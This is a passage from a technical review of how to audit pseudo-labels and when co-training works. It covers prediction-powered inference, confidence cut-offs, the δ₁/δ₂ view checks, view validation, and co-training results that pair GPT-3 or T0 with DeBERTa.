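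When estimating recall, it helps to divide the predicted negatives further by score, since missed positives are more likely near the cut-off. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a similar approach for a classifier of paragraphs about wages, a rare topic. In a simulation based on spot checks, the developers divided the paragraphs into ten groups by predicted probability, drew 60 from each and reweighted the results. The variance of the recall estimate was just over a third of the variance with random sampling.

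Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also oversample likely errors within each group. They then weight each example by the inverse of its relative chance of selection to keep the estimate unbiased. On a dataset of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 900 random ones. The gain was much smaller on most other datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, oversampling likely errors without first forming groups did slightly worse than random sampling.

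This approach is less attractive for auditing agreed labels. It relies on the classifier's scores to predict where the errors are, but the most harmful errors in co-training are those where both views are confident. An experimenter who uses it should still label plenty of the most confident cases. The Clopper-Pearson limits also no longer apply when examples within a group have unequal weights.

### Adding labels from another model

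A language model can label all 10,000 transcripts cheaply. Prediction-powered inference is a method for combining many such labels with a few human ones. To estimate what share of transcripts contain a false claim, it starts with the average human label (1 for false, 0 for accurate) and adds

λ × (average model label on all transcripts − average model label on audited transcripts).

If the model flags a smaller share of transcripts in the audit than in the whole collection, the audit probably contains too few false claims, and the correction raises the estimate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the model's labels get. This version requires a simple random sample. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a stratified version that chooses λ separately for each group.

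Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the gain. If n of N examples have human labels and ρ is the correlation between human and model labels, the result is about as precise as one from

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

human labels alone. With 300 random labels among 10,000 transcripts, this is 490 when ρ² is 0.4 and 372 when it is 0.2. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers the model not worth using below 0.2. Each group should have at least 30 human labels, with 15 as the absolute minimum.

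With few labels, the method can make an estimate worse, because the experimenter has to estimate λ from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for normally distributed data and unlimited model labels, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for n = 20 human labels and 0.14 for n = 50. Using the same labels for λ and for the final estimate also tends to make the intervals too narrow. Splitting the labels avoids this but raises the required correlation, to 0.35 for 20 labels.

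These gains apply to estimating how common false claims are, but the method is much less useful for estimating how often the agreed labels are wrong. The views' own labels can't help, because both views give the same label in every such case, which gives no indication of which labels are wrong. A third model could check the labels separately, but if it makes the same mistakes as the views, its judgements will correlate poorly with the real errors. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that uninformative predictions leave the required number of human labels unchanged. Arawjo also warns that when a small audit finds 100% agreement, the method's calculations assume the model is perfect, and suggests adding one artificial error in each direction to every group.

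Lee and colleagues use an older correction instead. Let p be the share of examples that a classifier flags, q₁ the share of true positives that it flags and q₀ the share of true negatives that it leaves unflagged. The corrected share of positives is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This formula still works when the mix of positives and negatives differs between the audit and the full data, as long as q₀ and q₁ are the same in both, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. But stratifying the audit by predicted class distorts the unweighted estimates of q₀ and q₁. For the agreed transcripts in the example, the unweighted counts give q₁ = 98.6% and q₀ = 92.5%, and the formula returns an impossible −2.5%. With the weighted values, q₁ = 79.3% and q₀ = 99.6%, it returns 6.1%.

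### Reusing labels

Labels that helped choose a layer, prompt or cut-off can't fairly test that choice. If probes on 28 layers all had a true accuracy of 80% and their scores on the same 75 labels varied independently, the best score would overstate accuracy by about 9 points on average. Scores from neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so the real bias is smaller. In the logic task, Villuri and colleagues found that choosing the layer inside each training fold changed the AUC by no more than 0.001. However, that experiment had 1,200 trials, and for the smallest model the same layer was chosen in all 30 folds.

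The safe procedure is to make every choice using the training labels before drawing the audit sample. Arawjo points out that these choices include informal adjustments, such as rewording the prompt after reading the disagreements. If an audit leads to a change, the experimenter needs new labels to test the revised version.

Confidence cut-offs are a useful exception, because *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) shows how to choose one and guarantee its error from the same audit. The method ranks all examples by the model's uncertainty. For each possible cut-off, it calculates an upper confidence limit on the share of the whole dataset that is both below the cut-off and wrongly labelled. It accepts the model's labels up to the point where this limit first exceeds a chosen tolerance, and experts label the rest.

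The procedure can test thousands of cut-offs without the usual correction for multiple tests because accepting more labels can never reduce the number of wrong ones. The true share of wrong labels therefore first exceeds the tolerance at a single point. The procedure can go past that point only if the confidence limit there is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time for a 95% limit.

The guarantee limits errors as a share of the whole dataset, including the examples that experts label. If an experimenter accepts 5,700 of 10,000 labels with a tolerance of 2%, up to 200 of the accepted labels may be wrong, or 3.5%. Co-training depends on this higher rate. The same procedure would not be valid if applied directly to the error rate among accepted labels, because that rate can either rise or fall as the cut-off moves in one direction.

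### Related examples and wrong audit labels

Sessions from the same repository often share a cause of error. The experimenter can ignore this if they draw transcripts individually at random and want to know only about the collection those transcripts came from. But it matters if the annotator labels several sessions from each repository to save time, or if the goal is to predict accuracy on new repositories.

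Suppose the 75 agreed positives come from 15 repositories, five from each, and the correlation between errors in the same repository is 0.3. The effective sample size is then 75 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 34. A sample of that size with no errors gives an upper limit of 8.4% instead of 3.9%.

If the audit finds some errors, a cluster bootstrap can account for this kind of dependence. It repeatedly draws whole repositories with replacement, recalculates the error rate each time and uses the spread of the results as an interval. Villuri and colleagues resampled their 30 logical structures rather than their 1,200 individual trials. Thirty clusters is a small number, and Arawjo found that nearly all kinds of bootstrap interval were too narrow in samples of fewer than 100. If the audit finds no errors, the cluster bootstrap is useless because every resample will also have none. Spreading the audit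 over many repositories is better than correcting for a few large ones afterwards.

Mistakes in the audit labels are especially harmful when the audit aims to show a very low error rate. If 1% of the audit labels are wrong, even perfect pseudo-labels have only a 22% chance of passing a 149-label test that allows no errors. Rechecking every apparent error is sensible, but it can only lower the error count. It can't reveal mistakes that the annotator and the views share, so a second person should also independently relabel a random sample of the apparent successes.

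The audit also needs a rule for counting unclear cases. If 3 of 75 agreed positives remain unresolved and the other 72 are right, leaving out the unresolved cases gives a limit of 4.1%, while counting them all as errors gives 10.0%. Reporting both limits is more honest than reporting only the first.

### Comparing the two views

To find out which view is better, the experimenter should score both on the same transcripts. Transcripts on which both are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. If only the probe is right on b of n randomly chosen transcripts and only the margin is right on c, the difference is

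(b − c) / n.

Only disagreements count, so a random audit contains little relevant evidence. In the example, 300 random transcripts would include about 9 confident disagreements. Even if the probe were right in 7 of them, two equally good views would produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time. The stratified audit has 75 confident disagreements, and the probe is right in 51 of them (68%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 78%). This is good evidence that the probe is right more often when the two views confidently disagree.

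This doesn't establish that the probe is more accurate overall. Confident disagreements make up only 3% of the transcripts, so the probe's advantage on them adds about one point to its overall accuracy. Most of its estimated lead of 4.3 points comes from the 4,000 other transcripts. If the probe alone is wrong on 6 of the 75 audited transcripts in that group and the margin alone is wrong on 12, the 95% interval for the overall difference in accuracy runs from about −0.1 to 8.7 points.

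Detecting small differences takes many labels. If two views disagree on 18% of examples, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points requires about 140 random labels, and a difference of 3 points requires about 1,600. For small paired samples with right-or-wrong outcomes, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which was more reliable in the worst cases than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues proposed.

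In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) compared two classifiers on a different task, predicting whether changing an irrelevant detail in a physics problem would noticeably reduce a model's confidence in the right answer. They wrote the problems in families of four. Within each family, the problems differed only in the irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory. One classifier was a probe on the model's hidden states. The other used the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words.

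On 135 families, the probe had an AUC of 0.760 and the entropy classifier 0.727. Mishra and colleagues resampled whole families 10,000 times and scored both classifiers on each resample. The difference of 0.033 had a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data are compatible with a clear lead for either classifier. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the true difference is 0.033, it would take roughly 1,400 families before the interval could be expected to exclude zero, and about twice as many to detect the difference reliably.

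Even this interval is probably too favourable to the probe. Its AUC was the highest of 28 layers, and the interval doesn't account for that selection. Also, 71% of the held-out families shared a template cluster with families in the training data. When Mishra and colleagues held out whole areas of physics instead, the AUC was still 0.750, but with so few areas they couldn't distinguish it from the results with shuffled labels.

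The ranking also depended on the measure. The probe had the higher AUC, but with false alarms held at 10%, it missed 71.4% of the sensitive families and the entropy classifier missed 64.3%. Before co-training, an experimenter should therefore compare the error rates of the labels each view would pass to the other, at the cut-offs that co-training will use.

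## How well earlier checks predicted whether co-training worked

Checking two views before co-training is worthwhile only if the checks predict the outcome. Two groups of researchers tested whether they do, one in 2002 and the other between 2009 and 2011, by comparing measurements of the views with training results. They used small tables of data, web pages and newsgroup posts, long before large language models' hidden states were available as views.

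### Measuring sufficiency and independence

Du, Ling and Zhou (2011), in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, reduce the assumptions behind co-training to two numbers. Delta-1 (δ₁) measures how far the views fall short of sufficiency. The experimenter trains one classifier on each view and a third on both views together, then estimates the accuracy of each by ten-fold cross-validation. If these accuracies are p₁, p₂ and p,

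δ₁ = 1 − min(p₁, p₂, p).

In an earlier paper with the same title, Ling, Du and Zhou (2009) split the features of a breast tumour dataset into two views. Accuracy was 96.6% and 95.4% for the separate views and 97.3% for the two together, so δ₁ was about 0.05.

Delta-2 (δ₂) measures how far the views depart from conditional independence. Using only examples of one class, the experimenter trains a classifier to predict a single feature of one view from the whole of the other view. The improvement over guessing is the classifier's accuracy minus the share of examples that have the feature's most common value. δ₂ is the largest improvement across all features, in both views and both classes. Suppose the word "homework" appears on 60% of course pages, and a classifier given only the links to those pages predicts whether the word is there with 75% accuracy. The improvement for that feature is 0.15,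 so δ₂ is at least 0.15.

Both numbers can be misleadingly low. If only 5% of work reports showed a certain kind of misbehaviour, a classifier that marked every report as innocent would be right 95% of the time, so two views that contained no information would have a δ₁ of 0.05. The problem is milder for false reports in general, because the same classifier would give a δ₁ of 0.37.

A feature that rarely varies can't add much to δ₂ either. A word that appears on 3% of course pages has an improvement of at most 0.03, since guessing that it is absent is already right 97% of the time. Similarly, suppose a language model answers YES for 90% of false reports and NO for 90% of accurate ones. Its final hidden state determines every answer, so a classifier could predict the answers perfectly from that state. But that would improve on guessing from whether the report is false by only 0.10, and by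 even less if the model were more accurate.

### What the thresholds predicted

Du and colleagues tested their two numbers on 30 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that includes medical records, credit applications and chess positions. The datasets had between 7 and 69 features and no natural division into views, so Du and colleagues split each dataset's features in two at random 20 times, which gave 600 pairs of views.

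They computed δ₁ and δ₂ for each pair using the whole dataset's labels. They then hid nearly all the labels and ran co-training with naive Bayes classifiers 20 times, each time with a different small labelled set. Co-training "won" if it was significantly more accurate than training on the small labelled set alone, "lost" if it was significantly less accurate, and "tied" otherwise.

| Result of co-training | Pairs of views | Average δ₁ | Average δ₂ |
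|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 137 | 0.194 | 0.157 |
| Tie | 331 | 0.281 | 0.230 |
| Loss | 132 | 0.278 | 0.299 |

Co-training on random splits did harm almost as often as it helped. On one split of a chess dataset in the 2009 paper, it lowered accuracy from 64% to 50%. δ₁ and δ₂ were both lower on average when co-training helped. Only δ₂ distinguished the cases where it did harm from those where it made no clear difference, which suggests that dependence between the views makes exchanging labels harmful rather than just useless. These groups overlapped a lot, though, since the standard deviation of δ₂ among the harmful cases was 0.174.

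Co-training won on every pair with δ₁ below 0.08 and δ₂ below 0.22. But Du and colleagues note that all these pairs came from just two datasets, one on breast tumours and one on skin diseases. If these datasets were a random sample of tasks that meet both thresholds, two successes out of two would rule out only failure rates above 78%.

The two datasets were also unusually easy to split. Each feature alone predicted the label with more than 79% accuracy in the tumour data and more than 70% in the skin disease data, so almost any split left plenty of information on both sides. Co-training won on all 20 splits of the tumour data and 17 of the 20 for skin diseases. In the chess data, where most single features were right only about 55% of the time, it lost on all 20. The thresholds may therefore have only picked out two datasets with very redundant features, rather than found the point at which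 co-training becomes safe.

A pair of views can satisfy the theory and still fail the thresholds. Du and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial examples with two views that were sufficient and conditionally independent by construction. The measured δ₂ was 0, as expected, but δ₁ was 0.136 because 1,000 examples were too few for the classifiers to learn the labelling functions exactly. A rule requiring δ₁ below 0.08 would have rejected this pair.

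It would also have rejected WebKB, the collection of university web pages on which Blum and Mitchell first showed that co-training worked. WebKB's page and link views scored 0.12 and 0.15. Du and colleagues consider both scores small and think they explain why co-training succeeds there. Their explanation is reasonable as a general pattern, but WebKB is outside the region where they found that co-training always won, so the region is too strict to serve as a requirement.

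The 2009 paper found different thresholds. Ling and colleagues used 32 datasets, with one split each, to learn a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no tests) that predicted from δ₁ and δ₂ whether co-training would win. The tree predicted a win if δ₁ was at most 0.23 and δ₂ at most 0.15. It was right on 29 of the 32 datasets (91%), but predicting that co-training would never win was right on 26 (81%). The tree's advantage of three datasets was measured on the same 32 datasets used to learn it.

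WebKB just passes the 2009 rule, but the skin disease data, which supply half the evidence for the 2011 region, fail it because their δ₂ was 0.20. The two rules have slightly different purposes, since one marks where co-training always won and the other best separates winning from not winning. Still, an experimenter who adopted either pair of numbers as a standard would be relying on a handful of datasets.

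In the 2009 paper, co-training had different effects on two medical datasets with the same δ₁ (0.21) and δ₂ (0.12), so these measures leave much of its effect unexplained. Accuracy rose from 66% to 75% on a heart disease dataset but went from 67% to 66% on a dataset about tumours.

### Why the checks failed with few labels

Du and colleagues then used δ₁ and δ₂ to choose the views. Their search started from a split of the features and tried moving each feature to the other view. It kept the move that gave the lowest δ₁ + δ₂, and stopped when no move lowered the sum. The single-start version made its starting split by ranking the features by an estimate of how well each predicts the label, then assigning them alternately to the two views. The most thorough version ran the search from 20 random splits and kept the best result.

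| How the views were chosen | Average δ₁ | Average δ₂ | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.260 | 0.229 | 5 | 17 | 8 |
| Search from one start, all labels | 0.205 | 0.130 | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| Search from 20 starts, all labels | 0.230 | 0.040 | 13 | 16 | 1 |
| Search from 20 starts, few labels | 0.385 | 0.001 | 8 | 17 | 5 |

When Du and colleagues used all the labels to choose the views, the thorough search changed co-training's record from 5 wins and 8 losses to 13 wins and 1 loss. Its views were slightly less sufficient than those from the single-start search but much less dependent on each other, and co-training won on five more datasets. This is better evidence for the checks than the thresholds are, because Du and colleagues changed the views and the results changed too. But the search also used the labels of the test examples, so 13 wins is what a check might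 achieve with information that nobody has before co-training.

In the last row, the search could use only the few labels that co-training itself started from, as it would in practice. Most of the benefit disappeared, and co-training did no better than EM, which needs only one view. EM uses a single classifier to estimate the labels of all the unlabelled examples, retrains the classifier on them and repeats until the estimates settle. EM also had 8 wins, 17 ties and 5 losses.

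Having few labels makes δ₁ too high and δ₂ too low. A classifier trained on only a handful of examples predicts the label badly even if its view is perfectly sufficient, so the view looks less sufficient than it is. A classifier trained to predict one view's features from the other can't learn the relation from three or four examples of a class, so it does no better than guessing and the views look independent. For 28 of the 30 datasets, δ₂ was practically zero.

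The search made this worse because it compared many splits and kept the one with the lowest estimates, which were often low only by chance. The measurements did not predict whether co-training would win. The average δ₁ was 0.298 where co-training won and 0.283 where it lost.

Du and colleagues give the sizes of the labelled sets in this experiment as fractions of each dataset, from 1/500 to 1/50. These work out to between about 3 labels (1/50 of 155 hepatitis patients) and about 18 (1/50 of 898 records on steel annealing), with a median of 7. Most of the sets had fewer than the ten examples that ten-fold cross-validation needs.

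Their conclusion that small labelled sets can't verify the assumptions therefore applies to sets of about 20 labels or fewer. They also ran the search on 20 of the artificial examples, and it failed to recover the true views, whereas with all 1,000 it misplaced only one of 20 features. They tested no sizes between these tiny sets and the complete datasets, so the study doesn't directly show what an experimenter can learn from a few hundred labels.

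Seventeen of the 30 complete datasets had 435 examples or fewer, so the "all labels" results give a hint of what to expect with about as many labels as Yang and colleagues have for work reports. An experimenter whose two views are a model's outputs and its hidden states also doesn't have to search thousands of possible splits, and so avoids picking one that did well by chance. But a hidden state with 4,000 numbers has nearly 60 times as many features as the widest of these datasets, and a classifier needs more labels to use them. A few hundred labels should be enough for a rough estimate of δ₁, especially for the logit margin, which is a single number. They may still be too few for δ₂, because each class has to be examined separately and the largest of 4,000 noisy improvements is very unstable.

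### Predicting from tasks already solved

In *Adaptive View Validation*, Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2002) used results from past tasks to predict whether two views would suit a new one, rather than checking whether the views satisfied the theory. They assumed that an experimenter had already used the same two kinds of view on many tasks and knew on which of them learning from two views had helped. A program could then learn what those tasks had in common and use it to make the prediction.

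For each task, the experimenter trains one classifier per view on the few available labels and records seven numbers:

- the share of unlabelled examples on which the two classifiers agree;
- the lower of their two error rates on the training examples, the higher of the two, and the difference;
- the complexity of the simpler classifier, that of the more complex one, and the difference.

A large difference in error suggests that one view is much weaker, and a large difference in complexity suggests that one classifier has overfitted the few labels. A standard program called C4.5 learns a decision tree from these numbers and the known results.

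Muslea and colleagues tried this on two sets of tasks. The 33 extraction tasks involved finding an item on a web page, such as a restaurant's phone number. One view was the text before the item and the other was the text after it. Each task had 6 labelled pages. The 60 text tasks involved predicting whether newsgroup posts would interest a particular user. Each example consisted of two documents, one per view, and each task had 70 labelled examples and 730 unlabelled ones. The text classifiers were naive Bayes models, which have no obvious measure of complexity, so for these tasks the tree could use only the first four numbers.

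When the program learned from two thirds of the tasks, its predictions for the remaining third were right 92% of the time on both sets. When it learned from one third (11 extraction tasks or 20 text tasks), its predictions were still right 90% of the time. Reducing the labels from 6 to 4 in the extraction tasks, or from 70 to 60 in the text tasks, made no significant difference.

Two views were worth using in 27 of the 33 extraction tasks, so always predicting success would be right 82% of the time. They were worth using in only 20 of the 60 text tasks, so always predicting failure would be right 67% of the time. The checks were more accurate than these baselines by about 10 percentage points for extraction and 25 for text.

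The learned tree published as an example for text relied almost entirely on how often the classifiers agreed. It predicted success if they agreed on more than 62% of the unlabelled examples and failure if they agreed on 59% or less. Between those levels, it predicted success only if the two training errors differed by a lot, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Muslea and colleagues attribute this branch to overfitting, and cases in that range account for half the tree's mistakes.

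For extraction, the tree split first on complexity, predicting success whenever neither rule needed more than one alternative pattern. It used agreement only for more complicated rules, where the cut-off was 83% rather than 62%. The same agreement rate can therefore suggest success for one pair of views and failure for another.

The error rates on each branch also let readers calculate how often these two trees recognised the tasks where using two views was a bad idea, which overall accuracy does not show. Each case in this table is a random division of a test task into labelled and unlabelled examples, with 20 cases per task.

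| | Extraction | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 220 | 400 |
| Cases where two views were unsuitable | 40 | 240 |
| Unsuitable cases that the tree caught | 22 (55%) | 235 (98%) |
| Suitable cases that it wrongly rejected | 2 of 180 | 13 of 160 |

The extraction tree was right 91% of the time but caught only 55% of the 40 cases that a check is supposed to catch. With 20 cases per task, those 40 must come from only about two tasks, so the 55% is very uncertain. The text tree caught nearly all such cases.

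The text tasks were artificial in a way that probably made prediction easier. *View Validation* (2002), a workshop version of the study, explains that the experimenters made the views incompatible by corrupting 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in one view, with 12 tasks at each level. Agreement is a good measure of this kind of deliberate damage, but conflicts between real views may be much harder to detect. Two classifiers that have different targets or share mistakes can agree on most examples and still be unsuitable for training each other.

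The text tasks also varied in how strongly their two views depended on each other, and EM clearly beat co-training where the dependence was strongest. Some of the 40 failures that Muslea and colleagues labeled "insufficiently compatible" may therefore have had little to do with incompatibility, though the tree still predicted them well.

The extraction tasks used a two-view method called Co-Testing instead of co-training. In Co-Testing, a person labels the examples on which the views disagree. Conflicts do less harm there because the person settles them, whereas in co-training a wrong pseudo-label goes straight into the other classifier's training set. Only the text tasks, which had corrupted labels, show that co-training's success could be predicted in this way.

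Muslea and colleagues got useful predictions from 70 labels, and even from 6, while Du and colleagues found their measurements useless with 18 or fewer. One reason is that the agreement rate is computed from hundreds of unlabelled examples, so it is much less noisy than measurements from a handful of labels. Another is that Muslea and colleagues learned their cut-offs from classifiers trained on equally few labels. If small training sets lower agreement by a similar amount in every task, they also lower the learned cut-off, and the bias does little harm. If an experimenter measures δ₁ on a dozen labels and compares it with a threshold from complete datasets, the threshold doesn't adjust for the bias.

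### A version for model outputs and hidden states

No published study appears to have tested whether such checks predict the result of co-training on a language model's outputs and hidden states. The closest recent work is on images. In *Meta Co-Training* (2023, since revised), Rothenberger and Diochnos build two views of a photograph by running it through two differently trained image models and keeping the vectors that each computes. They test these views for sufficiency and independence before co-training and conclude that the views appear to satisfy both conditions. Yet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ordinary co-training lost accuracy as the rounds went on.

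The independence test may be part of the explanation, because it pools all the classes instead of testing within each one. Two views that both predict the label well can't be independent across classes, since each gives information about the label and therefore about the other. If the pooled test shows little dependence, it has probably missed some. Another possible cause is that the training loop ran until no unlabelled photographs remained, so it eventually included labels the classifiers were unsure about.

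Rothenberger and Diochnos also report that co-training beat either view alone. This is consistent with the loss of accuracy, because they score co-training by multiplying the two classifiers' probabilities, and combining two classifiers can help even if exchanging labels does not. *TRiCo* (2025) also co-trains classifiers on pairs of fixed image models, and reports the final accuracy for four pairs. Results like these could be used to learn a predictive rule, but four pairs are far too few.

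For language models, researchers first need a collection of solved tasks that use the same two views. They already have labelled datasets for malicious prompts, flattering answers, lies and false work reports. They could hide most of the labels in each, as Du and colleagues did, measure the views with the remaining labels, run co-training and score the result against the hidden labels. The model, layer, prompt format and type of probe should stay the same across tasks, because Muslea and colleagues tie each rule to one pair of views and one learning algorithm, and changing only the wording of a prompt can change the logit margin a lot.

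Some of the seven numbers would need replacing. A probe with 4,000 weights can fit 70 labels perfectly, so its training error would be zero on every task and would predict nothing. Its cross-validated error is a natural substitute. The experimenter should measure agreement at a fixed coverage and separately for each label, and could replace complexity with how quickly each classifier improves as it gets more labels. Muslea and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that adding numbers of this kind cut the prediction errors by almost half.

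Replacing δ₂ is harder. Newer tests of conditional independence are more sensitive, but they can also mislead. In one artificial problem in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025), a common test rarely raised false alarms but failed to detect a real dependence, and a standard version of a second test often missed it too. Tuning the second test for sensitivity fixed this, but if the regressions it relies on are badly trained, tuning can cause false alarms from their errors. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) presents tests that use only unlabelled data, the first of which assumes the share of each class is known. For work reports, the 435 checked sessions provide an estimate of that share.

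When the views are outputs and hidden states from the same run, however, the experimenter already knows that they are dependent. The number of mistakes they share is more informative, because neither view can correct a mistake that both make. Counting shared mistakes requires trusted labels on a few hundred false reports, but it can be done for every solved task, and the count may predict the result of co-training better than δ₂ would.

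The definition of success matters as much as the measurements. Du and colleagues counted co-training as successful when it beat a classifier trained on the few labels alone, whereas Muslea and colleagues required it to beat EM in the text tasks, so the same run could pass in one study and fail in the other. For model outputs and hidden states, a good comparison would be a probe trained once on the trusted labels and the margin's most confident pseudo-labels, with no further exchange, because this would show whether co-training's repeated rounds add anything.

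Finally, the rule has to be tested on tasks that weren't used to develop it, and each task should count once, however many times the experimenter redraws the labelled set. Even 20 new tasks may be too few. If the rule predicted 18 of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 68% to 99%. If co-training succeeded on 70% of such tasks, always predicting success would be 70% accurate, which falls within that interval, so the experimenter still couldn't be confident that the rule was better.

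## Co-training experiments with language model outputs

Co-training with a language model's outputs as one view has worked on some tasks and failed on others. In *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models*, Lang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) paired GPT-3 and T0, which are now several generations old, with the hidden states of a much smaller model, DeBERTa. They didn't check the views beforehand, but they also trained each view on all the available labels and reported the accuracy of some pseudo-labels, so we can work out which failures a sufficiency test or a labelled audit would have caught.

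DeBERTa received the same text as GPT-3 or T0 but was a separate model, so its hidden states depended less on the other view than a model's hidden states depend on its own answers. Even so, Lang and colleagues describe the two views as highly dependent.

### Building the two views

GPT-3's provider gave users only the probabilities of possible next words. Lang and colleagues had four labelled examples per task and put each one in a separate prompt. For a new question, the output view was four lists of probabilities, one per prompt. The lists covered the label words and other words that GPT-3 often produced. For example, in TREC, a collection of questions sorted into six types, a high probability for "Date" helped identify questions that ask for a number.

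A small classifier called the label model turned the four lists into one prediction. It multiplied each list by its own table of weights, replaced negative results with zero, and combined the lists in a weighted sum. At first, it divided the probability of each label word by the probability GPT-3 gave that word when a placeholder such as "N/A" replaced the question. Placeholders corrected the threshold poorly in the logic task, but here they only set the initial weights, which co-training then adjusted.

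Anyone can download T0, so Lang and colleagues could train part of its input. They placed 20 trainable vectors, known as a soft prompt, before each question and left the rest of the model unchanged. Strictly speaking, the view in these experiments is the text of the question and T0 is part of the classifier, so the view contains much more information than GPT-3's probabilities. For DeBERTa, they trained only the last layer and a simple classifier on top of it.

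### Selecting confident labels

Lang and colleagues ranked the label model's predictions by its own scores. For DeBERTa and T0 they used the cut statistic, which favours examples whose neighbours have the same pseudo-label. It finds the 20 examples with the most similar hidden states and computes

J = Σ wᵥIᵥ,

where Iᵥ is 1 if neighbour v has a different pseudo-label and 0 if it has the same one. The weight wᵥ is 1/(1 + distance), so closer neighbours count more.

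The statistic then compares J with its expected value if the pseudo-labels were scattered at random. If a share p of all examples have the same pseudo-label as this one, random scattering would give J a mean of (1 − p)Σwᵥ and a variance of p(1 − p)Σwᵥ². For example, if p is 40% and all 20 neighbours are equally distant, about 12 of their labels would differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If only 3 differ, J is 4.1 standard deviations below the mean, and the example ranks high.

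Selecting examples with the cut statistic worked well on RTE, where the task is to decide whether a passage implies a given statement. T0 was right on 68.9% of the test questions, but 90% of its labels were right in the half of the training examples that the cut statistic ranked highest. Its labels for the other half must have been about as accurate as guesses.

The cut statistic can't detect mistakes that occur in clusters, however. If a model wrongly labels every work report worded a certain way as false, and those reports have similar hidden states, each report's neighbours will have the same wrong label, and the cut statistic will rank those labels as highly reliable.

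In the first round, each classifier labelled half of the unlabelled examples, and this share grew by 10 percentage points per round to 90% in the fifth. Every round discarded the old pseudo-labels and trained both classifiers from scratch, so early mistakes could be corrected. Lang and colleagues chose the 50% starting coverage using 500 true labels from TREC. At lower coverage, the label model assigned no confident labels for one type of question and very few for another, while at higher coverage its labels for other types became less accurate.

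### Results

CB is like RTE but has a third label for statements that the passage neither implies nor contradicts. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. All figures are test accuracy in percent. "Full labels" means the classifier trained on the whole training set with its true labels.

| Task | Output view | Output view at start | Output view after co-training | Output view, full labels | DeBERTa after co-training | DeBERTa, full labels |
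|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | GPT-3 | 62.8 | 64.9 | 67.8 | 67.4 | 93.3 |
| CB | GPT-3 | 76.8 | 83.5 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 95.2 |
| TREC | GPT-3 | 77.2 | 78.3 | 91.9 | 80.6 | 96.7 |
| RTE | T0 | 68.9 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 86.3 | 93.3 |
| CB | T0 | 58.9 | 67.9 | 80.4 | 67.9 | 95.2 |
| BoolQ | T0 | 56.4 | 49.1 | 86.9 | 48.9 | 86.1 |

Some of these differences reflect only a few answers. CB has only 56 test questions, so T0's improvement from 58.9% to 67.9% amounts to five more correct answers.

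DeBERTa also had an advantage on RTE and CB, because Lang and colleagues used a version already trained on MNLI, a large labelled dataset of the same kind of problem. On BoolQ and TREC, it had to learn the task from pseudo-labels alone, which may partly explain why results were so much worse on BoolQ than on RTE.

### RTE: an output view with too little information

The label model reached only 67.8% accuracy on RTE even when trained with the true labels of all 2,490 training examples, compared with 93.3% for DeBERTa. A sufficiency test would have shown that GPT-3's probabilities, as the label model used them, did not contain enough information to classify RTE questions accurately. The label model therefore had almost no room to improve on its 64.9% accuracy.

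The low ceiling doesn't fully explain why DeBERTa stopped at 67.4%. In Blum and Mitchell's experiment, the link view produced a poor final classifier but still supplied useful labels. At the start, T0 was only about six points more accurate than the label model, yet DeBERTa reached 86.3% when paired with T0.

Lang and colleagues attribute this difference to GPT-3's weaker view and to their access to T0's hidden states, which let them use the cut statistic on both views. Since the two experiments used different models, views and selection methods, the results can't show which of these mattered most. Lang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the label model's confident labels on RTE, which would help settle this.

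Exchanging labels also seems to have added very little. As a baseline, Lang and colleagues used Snorkel, which estimates how reliable each source of labels is without true labels, to combine GPT-3's answers. They then trained DeBERTa once on the result. This baseline reached 67.2% on RTE, about the same as five rounds of co-training. On TREC, co-training did much better, with 80.6% against 63.3%. But the label model was already 12 points more accurate than Snorkel on TREC before any exchange, so better starting labels may account for most of that lead.

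### BoolQ: confident labels that were almost random

On BoolQ, both views would have passed a sufficiency test, with accuracies of 86.9% for T0 and 86.1% for DeBERTa. Yet co-training reduced T0's accuracy from 56.4% to 49.1%. The starting accuracy was already a bad sign, because always answering "yes" would have scored 62%.

Lang and colleagues explain the failure by the total noise in the pseudo-labels. If Y is the true label and Ŷ the pseudo-label, total noise is

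η = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) + P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1).

This measure adds the share of truly negative examples labelled positive to the share of truly positive examples labelled negative. After the first training step, DeBERTa confidently labelled 3,270 examples "no", 40% of them correctly, and 1,848 "yes", 66% of them correctly. These figures give the following counts.

| | Correct answer is no | Correct answer is yes |
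|---|---|---|
| Labelled no | 1,308 | 1,962 |
| Labelled yes | 628 | 1,220 |
| Share labelled wrongly | 32.4% | 61.7% |

The two shares add up to 0.94. Lang and colleagues report 0.93, and rounding in the two precision figures can explain the difference.

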